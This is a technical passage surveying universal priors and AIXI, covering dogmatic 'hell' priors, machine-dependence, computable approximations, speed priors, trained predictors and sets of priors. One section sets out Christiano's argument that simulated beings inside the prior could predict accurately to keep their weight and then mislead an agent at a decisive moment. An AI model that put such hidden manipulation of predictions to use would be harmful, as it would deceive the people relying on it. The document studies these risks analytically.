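This is an ε-contamination with δ in place of ε, so the total variation distance from ξ is at most δ. As before, ν and ξ can't be told apart while the agent follows π, so ν's share stays at δ. Continuing with π is worth V_π under both. If the best plan that starts by deviating is worth V_dev under ξ, it is worth (1 − δ) V_dev under the new prior, since it earns nothing under ν. The agent therefore deviates only if

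V_dev > V_π / (1 − δ)

For small δ, the relative gain in expected value from deviating from π has to be more than about δ. If δ is 0.01 and π has an expected value of 0.50, the deviation must have an expected value of more than about 0.505.

So a small dogma changes only choices that were nearly tied. Under the original prior, the agent loses at most δ times the best available value, or about 0.005 here, which is within the 2d bound of 0.02. But the choice of whether to explore is often nearly tied, because exploring lowers reward immediately, while its benefits are uncertain and come later.

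The earlier bandit problem with a discount factor of 0.99 shows how much this can matter. The known arm's average reward is 0.5 per round, and the new arm's is either 0.1 higher or 0.1 lower. If π always plays the known arm, then under ν the first play of the new arm ends all rewards.

| Weight δ of the hell environment | Value that trying the new arm must promise | Agent tries the new arm if its probability of being good exceeds |
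| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 10.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.5005 | 12.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 20.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.556 | 67% |

An agent that starts at 50% expects 0.535 from trying the new arm, so a dogma of 1% doesn't stop it. An agent that starts at 15% never tries the arm because of the dogma, though it otherwise would. By its original estimate, this agent gives up less than 0.002 in value, but if the arm is good, it loses 0.1 every round. After a million rounds with the known arm, it still gives the hell environment a probability of exactly 1%, although a single play of the new arm that gave a reward of 1 would reduce that probability to zero.

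Every universal mixture gives some positive weight to such a hell environment for every computable policy π. On an ordinary machine, its program should be about as long as one that gives reward 1 forever after the same deviation from π. If the two environments have equal weight and π has value 0.5, their effects on the agent's choice cancel. They don't cancel if π has value 0.9, because the agent then has 0.9 to lose by deviating and only 0.1 to gain. The worrying machines are those on which hell environments have much shorter programs than the environments that reward deviation.

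### Where the dogma has no hold

One of the exceptions Leike and Hutter mention is that AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward. A dogmatic prior can keep a farsighted agent following a policy that gets every third bit right, because the agent always expects more reward later from following it. An agent that looks only one step ahead has nothing to lose at a step where it expects the policy to be wrong, so it deviates and discovers that nothing terrible happens.

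Environments in which the agent can return to every state are another exception, provided its horizon grows without limit. The Bayes-optimal policy then approaches the best possible value. But Leike adds that the agent's prior must contain only such environments, which excludes hell, a state the agent can't leave. AIXI's prior includes hell, so AIXI can get stuck even in an environment where it could revisit every state.

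Adding exploration also works. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp follows the Bayes-optimal policy but interrupts it with periods of exploration. If its horizon doesn't grow too fast, the average gap between its value and the best value still achievable goes to zero for any choice of machine. A single rewarded deviation refutes ν, so an agent forced to explore soon rules it out.

To meet this standard, BayesExp has to explore even when it believes that exploring will very probably be extremely harmful or dangerous. As Leike and Hutter note, it can also meet the standard by entering a trap, and so can Thompson sampling.

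### The search for a natural machine

The bad machines look artificial, so one could try to define a natural machine by requiring short interpreters in both directions between it and some reference machine. This requirement excludes dogmas about a complicated policy π, because K(π) would be large. However, someone still has to choose the reference machine, and dogmas about simple policies may meet the requirement.

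Müller observed that unnatural machines are hard to emulate, and tried to use this to avoid choosing a reference machine. The ordinary machine must read the whole million-bit string to emulate his bad machine, which can emulate the ordinary one after reading a single bit. He imagined a random walk among universal machines. At each step the current machine reads a random bit, and the walk moves to whichever machine the current one then emulates, possibly itself. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be natural weights, and machines that are hard to emulate would get little weight.

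Müller proved that no such stable shares exist. He constructed an endless chain of machines, each of which emulates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1 along the chain. A walk that enters the chain at its start has at least a 29% chance of following it forever. He compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine emulates many slightly modified copies of itself.

Stable shares exist for some restricted sets of machines, but then someone must choose the set. Müller also concludes, for a more general reason, that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. Suppose that strings describe the positions and velocities of particles in a gas. A string can list the positions first or the velocities first, and a computer can translate between the two formats. Translating the output of every machine in an acceptable set produces another set that is just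 as acceptable, so nothing in the mathematics favors either set.

That argument rules out a unique answer, but AIXI may not need one. Excluding the machines that give hell too much weight would be enough, and the argument doesn't show that this is impossible.

If no machine stands out, one could average over all of them. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, examines priors of the form

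P(x) = Σ H(U) × M_U(x), summed over all universal machines U

where H gives every machine a positive weight that a computer can approximate from below. He proves that these averages are exactly the same class of priors as Solomonoff's. Every average over machines equals the prior of some single machine, because a mixture of universal mixtures is again a universal mixture. Conversely, one can take any Solomonoff prior, remove a small part in the form of such an average, and find that what remains is another Solomonoff prior. Adding the part back expresses the original as an average over all machines.

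Averaging therefore only moves the arbitrary choice from the machine to the weights H. The class still contains every dogmatic prior. Young infers that if some universal machines are especially suitable for induction, a definition of them can't leave these weights arbitrary.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) argues that once people agree on a reference machine, it matters little which one they chose. In the paper, the machine can read a store of background information, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. A program can then be short because it points to something in the store, just as "Text of Hamlet" is a short description of the play for anyone who knows where to find a copy. If a more suitable machine is available, the store contains an interpreter for it, which a short program can call.

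They prove that a predictor can do much better than Solomonoff's prior with such a store only to the extent that the predictor's code contains information about the data that the store lacks. This is a good answer to worries about Müller's million-bit string, because a predictor can benefit from a bias toward that string only if someone knew the string in advance.

But the theorem covers only prediction. Conditioning on background knowledge doesn't weaken a dogma, because ν makes the same predictions as ξ until the agent itself deviates. Records of other people who broke the rule and prospered aren't evidence against ν, because ν penalizes only this agent's deviations. Agreeing on a machine in advance stops anyone from tailoring it to a particular policy, but the agreed machine could still happen to give some hell environment a weight of 1%.

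Another option is to rely only on conclusions that hold for every machine, as *Realism about the external world* does with its predictions. Leike and Hutter's results leave few such conclusions about agents, but Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove one in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They study universal agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. Under a Solomonoff prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, because universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions. This result concerns the agent's beliefs and doesn't ensure that the agent explores.

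Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice, although theorists often consider it irrelevant in the limit. As a remedy, they tentatively suggest training an approximate universal predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. But *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that, for computable approximations, the machine's influence is not guaranteed to disappear even in the long run.

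## What happens when Solomonoff's prior is approximated

Even if everyone agreed on a universal machine, nobody could use its prior, because no program can compute it. An agent has to approximate it with something simpler, which changes the prior. This change may make the agent's predictions only slightly worse and still reverse a choice that the agent can make only once.

### Why no program can compute the prior

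The prior probability of a string x is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with x. A computer can approximate this sum from below. It runs every program in turn, gives each a little more time in every round, and adds a program's weight to the total once the program has printed x. The total never falls, and it converges to the right value. But no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will eventually print x, so the computer cannot calculate how much weight is missing.

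Predictions are even harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of two such totals and can rise or fall as more programs are found. Suppose the programs found so far that continue x with a 1 have a total weight of 2^(−20), and those that continue it with a 0 have a total weight of 2^(−22). The estimated probability that the next bit is a 1 is then 80%. If a slow 18-bit program now turns out to continue x with a 0, the estimate drops to 19%. Solomonoff's predictions are only limit computable, which Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, define to mean that some program produces a series of guesses that converges to the correct value. One can stop such a program at any time and take its latest guess, but without knowing how accurate that guess is.

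Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument, retold in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, shows that a cleverer method would not help. For any computable rule that gives a probability for the next bit, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the one with the lower probability under the rule. A program can print this sequence by running the rule, so Solomonoff's prior gives the sequence a positive weight and learns to predict it. The rule never gives the correct bit a probability above ½, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most about 2^(−n). Every computable prior therefore gives probability zero to some computable sequence.

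### Exact and near-optimal versions of AIXI

An agent also has to turn these values into a choice. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's exact choices are harder to compute than nearly optimal ones, and one reason is ties. If two actions have different values, good enough estimates eventually show which is better. If the values are exactly equal, the estimates agree to more and more digits but never prove equality, so the agent can't find out that either action would be equally good.

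An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best avoids the problem. In the button example, if such an agent gave the unsafe world a probability of almost exactly 1%, it might take either action, and by its own estimate it would lose at most ε. Leike and Hutter point out that ε can shrink toward zero over time at any computable rate.

The other obstacle is Hutter's original definition of value over an infinite horizon, which counts only rewards in worlds that go on forever. Some programs in the prior stop producing observations at some point, as if the world had ended. Under this definition, an agent choosing between a reward of 1 just before the world ends and a tiny reward in a world that continues takes the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives. The table gives their results for an infinite horizon.

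| Version of AIXI | Can a program's guesses converge to its actions? |
| --- | --- |
| Exact or near-optimal, original definition | Not on some machines |
| Exact, revised definition | Not settled by these results |
| Near-optimal, revised definition | Yes, on every machine |

Even if approximations converge to AIXI's policy, no program can compute that policy exactly. Suppose one did. Then another program could run an environment that gives reward 0 while the agent follows the policy, and reward 1 at every step after it first deviates. AIXI would learn that following its own policy brings no reward there. But this environment has some prior weight w, so AIXI would always value deviating at w or more, and would eventually deviate from its own policy, a contradiction. On some machines, even an agent that accepts a loss of 1/9 at every choice would have to solve the halting problem, which no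 program can do.

Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, removes ties by changing the prior. His agent considers only programs in a language where every program finishes, so it can compute the value of each action to any precision. But if two actions had exactly equal values, it would compare them forever. Katayama therefore replaces the last digits of each prior weight with random ones, so that an exact tie has probability 0. This change can be arbitrarily small, and it makes the agent's choice computable with probability 1, although a near-tie may take a very long time to resolve.

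Exploration doesn't remove the limits either. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proves that no computable agent can approach optimal behavior in every deterministic computable environment. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version of Lattimore's BayesExp to construct a limit-computable agent that does so on average over time.

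### How much weight an approximation has to keep

One guarantee does carry over to approximations. Let P be the ideal prior over histories and Q its replacement, and suppose that for some positive number c

Q(x) ≥ c × P(x), for every history x

Suppose Q(x) ≥ cP(x) for every history x. If μ is the true environment, then ln(μ(x)/Q(x)) is at most ln(μ(x)/P(x)) + ln(1/c). Averaging over the data that μ produces shows that Q's total prediction error exceeds P's by at most ln(1/c), however long the agent runs. The condition allows Q to make a history much more probable than P does, but never less than c times as probable.

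| Replacement for the ideal prior | Fraction c it keeps | Most it can add to total prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination of 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Even mixture of the ideal prior with any other predictor | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Machine that runs ordinary programs after 7 extra bits | 1/128 | 4.9 |
| Any prior that a program can compute | No positive fraction everywhere | No limit |

The last row follows from Putnam's argument that for every computable prior there is a computable sequence it predicts badly. Along that sequence, the probability the computable prior assigns at least halves with nearly every bit, while the probability Solomonoff's prior assigns never falls below some positive number. A computable approximation can therefore meet the condition only relative to a more modest ideal than Solomonoff's prior. Meeting it relative to such an ideal is easy. A mixture that gives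 half its weight to a predictor with a known guarantee and half to one that merely seems to work well keeps the guarantee, with at most 0.69 added to the total log loss.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* uses Putnam's result to argue that two common defenses of the universal prior conflict. Defenders say that the arbitrary choice of machine is acceptable because different machines' predictions converge, and that the prior's uncomputability is acceptable because we can approximate it. But two computable approximations can rule out different sequences, and then the merging theorem no longer applies. Work by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart implies that at least one of the approximations must then give a positive probability to their disagreement growing to the maximum as both receive more of the same data. If we required all approximations to rule out the same sequences, they would all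 miss some of the same computable patterns, which the universal prior was meant to avoid.

Other measures of closeness are less useful here. A small total variation distance gives no such guarantee, because later data can magnify the distance. Owhadi and Scovel (2014), in *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference*, note that errors in the prior that are small in relative entropy are safer when the amount of data is fixed, but sensitivity to them can still grow without limit as data accumulate.

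For actions, the size of c matters more than whether it is positive. If c is 0.99, the total variation distance is at most 0.01, so an agent that plans with Q expects to lose at most 0.02 by P's estimate. A small c hardly limits this loss. For example, the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 keeps about 1% of the ordinary prior everywhere. This adds at most 4.6 to total prediction error, but the prior can still hold an agent to an arbitrary policy.

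### Dropping long programs

The simplest approximation keeps only the environments whose shortest program has at most L bits. If the discarded environments had total weight δ, the rescaled prior is exactly δ away from the original in total variation. δ goes to zero as L grows, but no program can compute how large L must be for a given δ.

Predictions in the remaining environments get slightly better, because each now has more weight. In a dropped environment, how much worse predictions get depends on which environments remain. Suppose the true environment repeats a particular random-looking pattern of 200 bits, and L is 150. A short program can still describe an environment that tosses a coin 200 times and then repeats the results forever. An agent with this hypothesis has a total error of about 139 while it sees the pattern for the first time, and predicts almost perfectly afterwards. If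 no remaining environment covers the true one in this way, the total error can grow forever.

The effect on action can be worse. Suppose that describing the unsafe world takes more than L bits, so truncation drops it. This moves agent B's prior by only 0.011, but B now presses the button. The expected loss from pressing is 0.1 by B's original estimate, but the loss in the unsafe world is 99. Truncation can also remove a hell environment that would have kept an agent from exploring, but only if that environment is complicated. Dogmas about simple policies remain because their programs are short.

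### Limiting the running time

A speed prior keeps long programs but penalizes slow ones. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define one as

S(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) / (steps p takes to print x), summed over all programs p that print x

Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight in the prior by the same factor as adding one bit to its length. The strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t.

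Suppose the true environment is deterministic and its program takes n³ steps to print n symbols. The speed prior multiplies that program's usual weight by 1/n³, so the bound on total error grows by 3 ln n, or about 41 after a million symbols. Doubling the number of symbols adds about 2, so the average error per symbol goes to zero. Filan and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for every environment whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, including random ones. When such an environment is deterministic, the number of mistakes the predictor makes grows at most logarithmically with the number of symbols. If the program instead takes 2^n steps, the bound grows by 0.69 per symbol, so it guarantees nothing better than guessing by coin flip.

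The best method Filan and colleagues give for computing the speed prior takes doubly exponential time in the length of the string. They prove that no method can compute it in polynomial time, even approximately. If one could, a fast program could use it to print, at each step, the symbol to which the predictor gave the lower probability. The predictor would be wrong every time, but by the bound it makes few mistakes on any sequence that a fast program can print. The proof uses the one-sided condition, since an approximation accurate to within a fraction ε adds at most −ln(1 − ε) to the error.

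Jürgen Schmidhuber's original 2002 speed prior penalizes length twice as heavily. It takes only exponential time to compute, and polynomial time along sequences that are fast to compute. Filan and colleagues show that it makes few mistakes on such sequences, but they left open whether it predicts random ones well. Vovk's 1989 method runs in polynomial time because the user sets limits on time and program length in advance, and it can fail in environments that exceed those limits.

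A time penalty can change an action even when it hardly affects prediction. If the unsafe world takes ten times as long to simulate as the safe one, B's probability for the unsafe world falls from 1.1% to about 0.11%, and B presses. The error budget in the unsafe world rises by only 2.3.

### Restricting the hypotheses

Most practical Bayesian methods use a much smaller class of hypotheses, such as coins with an unknown bias. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, show that Solomonoff's prior always gives the data at least a constant fraction of the evidence that such a model gives it. Their result covers models with finitely many bounded, continuous parameters, under some computability and smoothness conditions.

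To prove it, they construct one program that imitates the whole model. The program draws a rough parameter value, refines it as it prints more data, and prints data at random according to the current value. It refines the value fast enough that the probability it gives any data stays within a factor of e^(π²/6), or about 5.2, of the probability the model gives. Using Solomonoff's prior instead of the model therefore adds at most about 1.6 to the total error, plus 0.69 for each bit needed to describe the program.

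If the data alternate between 0 and 1, an agent that considers only coin-toss models ends up treating each symbol as a fair toss and adds about 0.69 to its error at every step, even though a very short program predicts the sequence perfectly. Restricting the class of models helps when the class contains the true one, because the true model then gets more weight. Raising that weight from 2^(−50) to 1% cuts the error budget from 35 to 4.6.

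Joel Veness and colleagues built the best-known agent of this kind, MC-AIXI, in 2011. It predicts from a mixture of models that look back a limited number of steps, and it estimates the value of its plans by random simulation. An agent that looks back 20 steps can't use a warning it received 21 steps ago, so it may press the button it was warned about even if it predicts nearly everything else correctly.

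### Training a network to imitate universal prediction

A neural network can learn to predict as a Bayesian mixture would, without listing the hypotheses. The trainer draws an environment from a prior, generates data from it, and adjusts the network to give the data a higher probability. The mixture is the predictor with the best average score over many environments. In 2024 Grau-Moya and colleagues applied this idea to random programs of limited length and running time for a universal machine.

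Later work varies the source of the data. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) passes random strings through networks with random weights and trains a transformer on the results. The transformer did better than chance at predicting six simple datasets it had never seen. It beat a Markov model, which predicts from the last few symbols, on some of them, and it improved with scale. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) generates its data with programs in a minimal language in which every string of instructions runs, and it cuts off their output at a fixed length. Because of such limits, even a perfectly trained network would learn a truncated, time-limited prior.

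*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* measures the gap between a trained network and the exact Solomonoff mixture by η, the network's average excess loss in bits over a whole sequence. In an environment with prior weight w, the network's prediction error can exceed the mixture's by up to order η/w, and this bound is tight.

The proof of tightness uses a history that is rare under the mixture but certain in one environment. Suppose the history has a probability of one in a million under the mixture, the environment has about the same prior weight, and η is 0.01. After this history, the network can replace its next 10,000 predictions with coin flips. This adds 10,000 bits to its loss one time in a million, or 0.01 bits on average. In that environment, the coin flips add about 6,900 to the total error, while the exact mixture's total error is at most about 14.

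If environments occur with their prior probabilities, the average excess error is only of order η. Trainers can therefore protect a rare but important kind of environment by including it more often in training. If no environment is more than C times as common in use as in training, the average excess error is at most of order log C + Cη. With finitely many training examples, even η can be infinite, because the predictor may assign zero probability to something that was not in its training data.

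Because an agent chooses its own data, it can also take actions that were rare in training. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) considers a network trained on data from one policy and used to plan another. The excess error can then be of order κη/w, where κ measures how much more often the new policy takes some course of action than the training policy did. The rarity of the actions and the rarity of the environment multiply only if the history reveals the rare environment before the prediction is made. Planning makes the problem worse because it favors actions whose results the network overestimates.

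In the button example, a tiny prediction error is enough to change the agent's action. Suppose the training policy pressed the button in one episode out of a thousand, and the exact mixture gives a press a 1.1% chance of disaster, as B does. A network that puts this chance at 0.9% adds only about 0.0000003 bits to its average loss, but an agent that plans with it presses the button. If the training policy never pressed the button, the network could predict anything about the result of pressing it and still have a loss gap of zero.

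Suwandi also gives a bound on the error in a policy's estimated value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any number c, the error is at most

(chance of entering a course of action more than c times as common as in training) + √(0.35 × c × η)

With c = 10 and η = 0.0001, the second term is about 0.019, so the bound is useful if the policy mostly stays within what training covered. If the policy presses a button nobody pressed in training, the first term is 1 and the bound gives no information.

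Researchers disagree about whether ordinary language models also approximate Solomonoff's prior. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they do, and Ebtekar and colleagues see evidence that frontier AI systems roughly do. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that more computation only improves the solution to the same prediction problem, without adding a mixture over programs. On this view, the training data supply most of the assumptions that make learning succeed. *Solomonoff induction* also questions whether the theory will explain how networks generalize. Young adds that the comparison leaves out training, since Solomonoff's method predicts a single sequence and has no separate stage for learning from a dataset. The evidence on both sides concerns typical performance,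 so it can't show what a language model would predict after a history that is rare in its training data.

### Hypotheses that contain agents

In the constructions above, a predictor goes wrong at a bad moment because someone designed the example that way. Paul Christiano argued in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) that Solomonoff's prior may itself contain hypotheses in which agents deliberately time such errors.

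Some short programs simulate universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of them. Such beings might work out that an agent elsewhere uses the universal prior to make important decisions. That prior includes a hypothesis that simulates the beings' universe and reads its output from a particular place in it. If the beings control that place, they control what the hypothesis predicts. They could predict the agent's data accurately so that the hypothesis keeps its weight, and then make a false prediction when a decision matters to them.

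As with a hell environment, accurate predictions alone don't distinguish such a hypothesis from the honest one, so the odds between them still depend on the lengths of their programs. In the button example, if the honest hypothesis assigns probability 1 to the button being safe, a hypothesis that predicts disaster needs a share of just over 1% to stop the agent from pressing. It has that share even if its program is 6 bits longer than the honest one. If the honest hypothesis instead assigns probability 1 to the button being unsafe, the deceptive hypothesis needs a share of over 99% to make the agent press, so its program must be at least 7 bits shorter.

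The outcome therefore depends on which program is shorter, and nobody has calculated this. A natural objection is that the beings must guess which universal machine the user has and which data the user will see, and must divide their efforts among many possible targets. Halving the effort spent on a target adds about one bit to the length of their hypothesis. Christiano's answer is that the honest hypothesis also needs many bits, because it must pick out one stream of data from everything that happens in our universe. The beings can save bits by concentrating on the streams that people use for important decisions. This makes the argument hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the beings' program is shorter.

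Another objection is that simulating the evolution of intelligent life takes an enormous amount of computation. A speed prior penalizes a running time of 10^50 steps as much as 166 extra bits of program length. But an honest hypothesis that simulates our universe from its beginning receives a similar penalty, so a speed prior helps only if some faster honest hypothesis predicts the data well. Practical approximations are also unlikely to run such a simulation, though a trained network can fail after a rare history even if it contains no agents.

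A hypothesis loses its posterior weight when it makes a false prediction, and the ln(1/w) bound limits the total damage to predictions. This is reassuring for an agent that makes many small decisions, but it doesn't help an agent that makes a single irreversible one.

### When utility has no upper limit

So far rewards have been bounded, so a hypothesis needs a substantial share of the probability to change the agent's action. If rewards are unbounded, a hypothesis with a tiny share can change the action if the rewards or losses it predicts are large enough. Kadane and Chuang found a similar problem with unbounded losses under ordinary priors. The problem is worse under a universal prior because expected utilities may not exist.

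In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), Peter de Blanc studied an agent that considers every computable rule that connects actions to outcomes and fits the data so far. He proved that the expected utility of every action is undefined if the weights of these rules don't fall faster than every computable function and the size of the utility exceeds some computable function that grows without limit.

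The reason is that short programs can print extremely large numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any program of at most n bits prints before it stops. B eventually grows faster than every computable function, since otherwise such a function could be used to solve the halting problem. For each n, some hypothesis not much longer than n bits fits all the data so far and then gives the next action an outcome whose utility is at least B(n) in size. Its weight shrinks with n, but only at a computable rate, so weight times utility grows without limit. Expected utility is a sum of such products, and it can't converge unless they shrink to zero. More data don't help, because hypotheses of this kind exist for any finite record.

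Successive approximations may then never settle on an action. In a simplified example, hypothesis n has probability 2^(−n). Under that hypothesis, action A has a payoff of 4^n if n is odd, and action B has that payoff if n is even. An agent that considers only the first few hypotheses gets the following total expected payoffs.

| Hypotheses included | Total for A | Total for B | Better action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
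| 1 | 2 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | B |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | A |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | B |
| 5 | 42 | 20 | A |

Each new hypothesis reverses which action is better, even the 51st, which changes the prior by less than one part in 10^15.

This result does not apply to AIXI because its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and its discounted total is finite. An agent with unbounded utility would need a prior that violates de Blanc's assumption about weights. A speed prior does so in one special case, where a program has to run for at least as many steps as the utility it delivers. Dividing the program's weight by its running time then cancels the utility, and the expected total is at most 1. But if the outcome is a number written in ordinary digits, a program can print a thousand-digit number in a few thousand steps, and the sum diverges again.

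## Acting on a set of priors instead of one

An agent that does not trust its exact prior can use a set of priors instead. It calculates each action's expected value under every prior in the set and takes the action whose lowest expected value is highest. This protects the agent against errors in any one prior, but small changes to the set can still change which action it takes.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule an axiomatic basis in 1989, partly in response to the Ellsberg paradox, as *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* recounts. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather draw from the first urn, whichever color wins the $100 prize. No single prior explains this, because a prior that makes red unlikely in the second urn makes blue likely. But if the set of priors contains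 every possible proportion, the worst expected value of a draw from the second urn is zero for either color, while a draw from the first is worth $50.

### A lower threshold for the button

Take the set of all priors that contamination of size ε can produce from a prior P. For any action, the worst contamination puts all its weight on the hypothesis under which that action pays least. The action's lowest expected value is therefore

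(1 − ε) × V_P(a) + ε × (lowest V(a, h) over all hypotheses h)

With ε = 0.002, pressing the button is worth 0.998 × (1 − 100p) − 0.002 × 99, where p is the probability P gives to the unsafe world. Not pressing is still worth 0, so the threshold for pressing falls from 1% to about 0.8%. Agent A, at 0.9%, now values pressing at −0.098, and agent B, at 1.1%, values it at −0.298, so neither presses.

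A and B now agree, but only because the boundary no longer lies between them. An agent at 0.79% still presses, and one at 0.81% does not. The boundary also depends on the size of the set.

| ε | Presses if the unsafe world's probability is below | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | Presses | Does not press |
| 0.001 | 0.90% | Presses | Does not press |
| 0.002 | 0.80% | Does not press | Does not press |
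| 0.005 | 0.50% | Does not press | Does not press |
| 0.01 | 0% | Does not press | Does not press |

A stops pressing when ε exceeds 0.00101, A's robustness radius. An agent with the same prior therefore presses if it sets ε at 0.0010 but not if it sets ε at 0.0011.

If any prior in the set is correct, the agent's expected reward is at least the worst-case value it calculated. In return for this guarantee, the agent gives up expected reward of at most ε/(1 − ε) times the range of payoffs by its original estimate, or about 0.2 for the button. Moving P by a total variation distance d changes the guaranteed value by at most d times the range. As with a single prior, a small change in P has little effect on the value of the best action but can change which action is best.

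Randomizing doesn't remove the jump. If an agent presses with probability q, its worst-case value is q times the worst-case value of pressing, so the best q is 0 or 1. In the bet that pays 1 for naming which of two hypotheses is true, tossing a coin can be the best choice because it guarantees an expected payoff of ½. But with ε = 0.002, an agent that gives the first hypothesis a probability of 50.09% tosses a coin, while one that gives it 50.11% always names the first.

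In *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods*, Cattaneo (2013) argues that choosing by the worst case is in general no more robust than ordinary Bayesian choice. In his example, an agent has seen six successes in seven trials and must bet on the next one. Betting on success wins 1 or loses 4, and betting on failure wins 4 or loses 1. The agent's prior works like s imaginary earlier trials, of which a fraction t were successes, so it gives the next success a probability of (6 + st)/(7 + s). The agent lets t take any value between 0 and 1 but still has to choose s, for which 1 and 2 are both popular values.

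| s | Probability of success | Worst value of betting on success | Worst value of betting on failure | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% to 87.5% | −0.25 | −0.375 | Success |
| 2 | 66.7% to 88.9% | −0.67 | −0.44 | Failure |

The choice switches at s = 4/3. An agent with a single prior that fixes t at ½ switches at the same point, so using a set of priors does not make the choice more stable here.

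Defenders of sets of priors can answer that the agent need not choose when its priors disagree, so both bets stay open at s = 1 and at s = 2. Cattaneo replies that this changes the problem, and that one could also give an ordinary Bayesian the option of staying undecided. If that option is worth 0.1, the single-prior agent with s = 1 also declines to bet, since it values its better bet at only 0.0625.

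### When data widen the range

Updating a set of priors raises a difficulty that updating a single prior does not. Suppose one coin is fair and a second coin, tossed independently, lands heads with an unknown probability z anywhere from 0 to 1. An agent can buy a ticket for 0.4 that pays 1 if the fair coin lands heads. The ticket's expected profit is 0.1 under every prior in the set, so the agent plans to buy it.

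Before the agent buys, someone tosses both coins and tells it only whether they match. If they do, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is z, and if they don't, it is 1 − z. Either way, the probability was exactly ½ and can now be anything between 0 and 1, a widening that statisticians call dilation. The ticket's worst-case value is now −0.4, so the agent refuses it. The agent could have predicted this refusal before hearing whether the coins matched.

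Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, treat updating a set of distributions as a game against a bookie who picks one of them. The timing of that pick matters in the coin example. If the bookie must fix z before the tosses, the ticket is worth 0.1. An agent that takes the worst case after hearing the result acts as if the bookie could set z to 0 after a match and to 1 after a mismatch.

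Lim (2026) proves in *Partially Identified Ambiguity* that choosing by the worst case after seeing the data is equivalent to planning in advance against a larger set of beliefs, which can include beliefs the agent had excluded. In the coin example, the larger set includes the belief that the fair coin never lands heads. In Lim's own example, every prior in the agent's set gives a new policy an expected effect of zero. But if the agent takes the worst case after seeing the result of a study with accuracy p, it assigns an expected loss of 2p − 1 to approving the policy whatever the study finds, so approval looks worse when the study is more accurate.

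Lim also characterizes when this cannot happen, for sets whose priors all make the same predictions about the data. The agent must have one fixed distribution over what the data could reveal in principle. For each thing they could reveal, it may have a separate set of beliefs about the rest, as long as choosing a belief from one set doesn't restrict the choice from another. The coins fail this condition because the same z governs both matches and mismatches. Lim recommends taking the worst case after seeing the data only when the condition holds.

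### Infra-Bayesianism

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020) began a theory of sequential decisions based on sets of priors. The theory is meant for agents whose prior leaves out the truth. The real world contains other agents at least as complex as the one reasoning about it, so that agent's hypotheses are unlikely to include a complete and correct description of the world. But an incomplete description can still be correct. For instance, a household robot might have good probabilities for its own movements and only a range of possibilities for what people will do.

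A hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism is therefore a closed convex set of distributions. (Convex means that the set also contains every mixture of its members.) The agent may still have ordinary prior weights w over several hypotheses of this kind, and it then values a policy π at

Σ w(i) × (lowest expected reward of π under hypothesis i), summed over all hypotheses i

The contamination formula is a special case in which P has weight 1 − ε and a hypothesis that leaves everything open has weight ε. These weights are themselves a prior, so the agent can still be close to a decision boundary.

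*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) describes how such an agent updates. For each distribution in the set, the agent keeps the part that fits the observation and adds an offset, which is the reward its policy gets under that distribution in the cases the observation has ruled out. It then takes the worst case of the sum and rescales the whole set together.

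This repairs the plan in the coin example. If the coins match, buying the ticket contributes 0.5z − 0.2 and the offset from the plan to buy after a mismatch is 0.3 − 0.5z, so the total is 0.1 for every z. If the agent refuses, only the offset remains, and it can be as low as −0.2. The agent therefore buys, as it planned. The drawback is that its choice depends on what it would have done in cases it knows did not occur.

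When every hypothesis contains a single distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four simulated bandit problems, and the two agents' results were identical.

### Regret bounds and recoverable mistakes

An agent of this kind also has to learn which hypothesis is true. Its regret over T rounds is

T × V* − expected total reward

where V* is the most that an agent could guarantee per round if it knew the true hypothesis, but not how the environment would use the freedom that hypothesis leaves. An agent with no regret by this standard may still earn much less than the best action would have earned.

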